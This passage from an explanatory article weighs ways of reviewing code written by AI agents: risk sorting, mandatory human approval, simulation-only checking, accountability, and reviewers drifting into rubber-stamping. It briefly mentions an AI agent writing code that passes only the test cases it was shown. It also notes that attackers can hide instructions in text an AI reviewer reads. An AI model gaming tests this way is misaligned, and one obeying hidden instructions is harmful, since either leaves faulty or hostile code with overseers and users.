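They also report that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower, which is impossible. Houck reads this as 3.3 times as fast, or about 70% less time. Some of that reduction would also come from selection, since simple changes close sooner under any system.

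CodeRabbit uses a looser version among its own engineers. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most low-risk changes ship without human review, and that engineers who ship risky changes without asking for review lose this freedom until their record improves. Gill would have an engineer who owns the area review any change to payments, access rights, database structure or shared interfaces, whoever wrote it. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. In the online shop, the leap-year fix alters one line, but that line also decides whether gift vouchers work.

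Sorting requires someone to know which changes are risky, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which ones need closer scrutiny. Sorting also reduces how much of the code people see. Adams and colleagues think this effect is small for now, because RADAR mostly handles changes that differ from the ones people usually review, but they think it could grow as the system takes on more.

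### How much time risk sorting saves

The invented figures in this table are for a team of eight engineers. In the last row, 40% of the changes are low-risk and the team reads only a tenth of those.

| Changes per week | Time per review | Review hours per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 40, all read | 30 minutes | 2.5 |
| 80, all read | 45 minutes | 7.5 |
| 80, with 51 read | 45 minutes | 4.8 |

Agents have tripled the review load, and sorting removes more than half of the increase. The team saves 21.6 hours a week and leaves about 29 changes unread, so each unread change saves 45 minutes. The saving disappears when the share of unread changes with a fault reaches

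e = s/(c·H)

Here, s is the hours saved per unread change, c is the share of faults a reviewer would have caught, and H is the extra hours of work a fault causes once it is in the codebase. The limits below assume that c is 50%.

| Extra cost of a merged fault | Limit if a review takes 45 minutes | Limit if a review takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 15% | 5% |
| 40 hours | 3.75% | 1.25% |
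| 200 hours | 0.75% | 0.25% |

The last column is probably more realistic, because low-risk changes are usually quick to read. If they take 15 minutes each and the average for all changes is still 45 minutes, sorting reduces the load only from 7.5 hours to 6.6. But if a reviewer catches 20% of faults instead of 50%, every limit is 2.5 times as high, because reading the changes would have prevented fewer faults.

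The team can estimate the fault rate from the tenth of changes it still reads, but that sample is small, at about three changes a week or 166 a year. If 15% of changes were faulty, the team would find out within a few months. If 0.75% were faulty, the year's sample would contain about one fault, and the reviewer would have an even chance of missing it. Where a single fault could take up 200 hours, the sample is too small to establish in time that skipping review is safe.

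### Human approval for every change

Many organisations keep a simpler rule that a person must approve all AI-written code. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-maintained free operating system, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, require human review of all pull requests. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* points out that many developers let agents run commands and edit files without asking, using the developer's full permissions. Approval before merging may then be the first time anyone looks at what the agent did.

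Another reason for human review is that an attacker can hide instructions in text that an AI system reads, and no known method fully prevents this. Guidance from Defra, the British government's environment department, therefore requires human approval before AI output can merge code, and a second reviewer where security is critical. An AI reviewer would be a weak defence against hidden instructions, because they could mislead it too.

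In 2026, Debian's developers voted on eight proposals about AI contributions and chose "Responsible Use of Generative AI". Debian's *General Resolution* lists the proposals and the results. A ban on AI contributions needed a three-to-one majority, but 257 developers voted against it and 144 voted for it. The winning proposal also beat one that would have accepted only contributions people had written themselves, by 251 votes to 139.

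Under the winning text, quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output before submitting it. They are encouraged but not required to disclose AI use. A contributor who carefully reads their own agent's code has met this standard, even if nobody else reviews it. In practice, Debian requires authors to check their own submissions and leaves review by others to its existing customs.

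A human reviewer may know something that no document mentions, such as that the warehouse closes on public holidays, and can refuse to merge code until someone explains a strange result. Most firms still try to require human approval. In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said their developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

But the rule requires an approval, which takes one click. Only 26% of the same respondents were very confident that they understand AI changes as thoroughly as human ones. Another 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* objects that Debian relies entirely on human review to address AI risk, and that such review comes under strain as volume grows. It cites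 an OX Security analysis that found AI code no worse than human code line for line and attributed the danger to its volume.

If the team of eight still has only 2.5 hours a week per engineer for review but must approve all 80 changes, each change gets 15 minutes instead of the 45 it needs. Every change would have human approval, but the riskiest would get no more time than a spelling correction. Requiring human approval works better if the team also limits how many changes agents may open or gives reviewers more hours.

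### Tests and simulations instead of human review

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans," according to Newman and colleagues. People describe what they want, and the company relies on automated checks of the result. This approach is often called a software factory.

For the online shop, such checks might include a simulated year of orders, with customers who redeem vouchers, move house and ask for deliveries on 29 February. Engineers would have to hide some of these cases from the coding agent. Otherwise, it could write code that works only for the cases it was given.

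A strength of this approach is that a simulation can run the same checks on every change and test how the whole shop behaves rather than how a few altered lines look. Cate's audit suggests that human review is a weaker safeguard than people assume, and Sumner's port of Bun shows that a large program can work even though nobody has read all of it.

But Bun had an older version to copy, and its huge test suite still missed some faults. A simulation contains only the situations that a person or agent thought to include. If nobody thinks of the year 2100, the shop can pass every simulated order and still get that year wrong. StrongDM's rule shows that a company is willing to work this way, but not how many faults reach its customers or how many a reviewer would have caught.

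How much review matters depends on who uses the software. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can delete a failed experiment and try again, whereas the team may have customers' money in its database and undocumented rules in its code. Osmani also quotes the programmer Peter Steinberger as saying "I don't read much code anymore", but warns that working this way loses its speed without strong tests.

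Most developers seem unwilling to go this far. Houck reports earlier research in which developers wanted AI to flag dangerous changes and handle routine checks, but not to merge code by itself or take final responsibility.

### Who answers for a merged change

Traditionally, an approval made the whole team responsible for a change. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it, although there may be no human approver in this case.

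Debian's answer is similar to that of most people who chose either. The contributor who submits a change is responsible for it, and any large automated process needs a human overseer who answers for what it does. This clear rule gives the person who starts an agent a reason to check its work, but it is hard on people who don't know enough to check. A marketing manager at the shop can now ask an agent for a new discount and have a pull request within minutes, without knowing that it might affect how the shop calculates tax.

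It may help to separate deciding that the discount is a good idea from noticing when the code fails and repairing it. The marketing manager can do the first, but the second takes an engineer who knows the system and can stop the change. Meta's on-call requirement brings these duties closer together, since the code authors who are allowed to skip review belong to a group that is called when something breaks.

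Tools can also unintentionally shift responsibility for checking AI comments. One interviewee avoided running AI review on colleagues' pull requests because whoever runs it has to verify all of its comments. When a bot posts the same comments automatically, the pull request's author has to verify them instead. Newman and colleagues found that pull request authors often did not engage with AI comments at all, so the comments may go unchecked.

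Accountability also depends on records of defects. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, while 30% said theirs track AI token use. CodeRabbit counts the defects each engineer introduces. This gives engineers a reason to be careful, but also to avoid the oldest and most fragile code, or to describe a defect as something else.

### Signs that review has become nominal

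A team that requires approval for every change may not notice when reviewers stop reading. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human pull requests in those projects fell.

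Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments depends on how many problems a reviewer finds as well as how closely they look. If agents' code improved during 2025, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less.

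Yu and colleagues tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date and found that experience mattered more. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and half of these reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality over time.

Reviewsaur found that 62% of approvals contained no words, 8.5 percentage points more than in the same repositories in 2022. One in 23 merged pull requests had received a request for changes. It also counted 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the change. These are good evidence of review in name only, but they account for less than 1% of the pull requests it studied. Each of these signs can have a harmless explanation.

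| Sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| An approval comes faster than anyone could read the change | The reviewer helped write it or had already seen it |
| Review time stays flat while changes grow | The extra lines are generated or repetitive |
| Reviewers approve more and comment less | The code is better, or a tool raised the problems first |
| Reviewers almost never ask for changes | Authors check their work before asking for review |

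Several signs together are more worrying than one, especially if faults in production also rise. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, taking a second look after a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates beside later defects, but they did not test any of these. A careful reviewer who handles a reliable agent's simplest changes would also have long runs of approvals.

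A more direct check is to have a second engineer re-read a few approved changes each month without seeing the first review. At 45 minutes per change, re-reading ten would take each of the team's eight engineers less than an hour. If the second reader keeps finding serious faults in changes that the first approved without comment, the team knows that its approvals are poor evidence that a change is sound, whatever its average review time.
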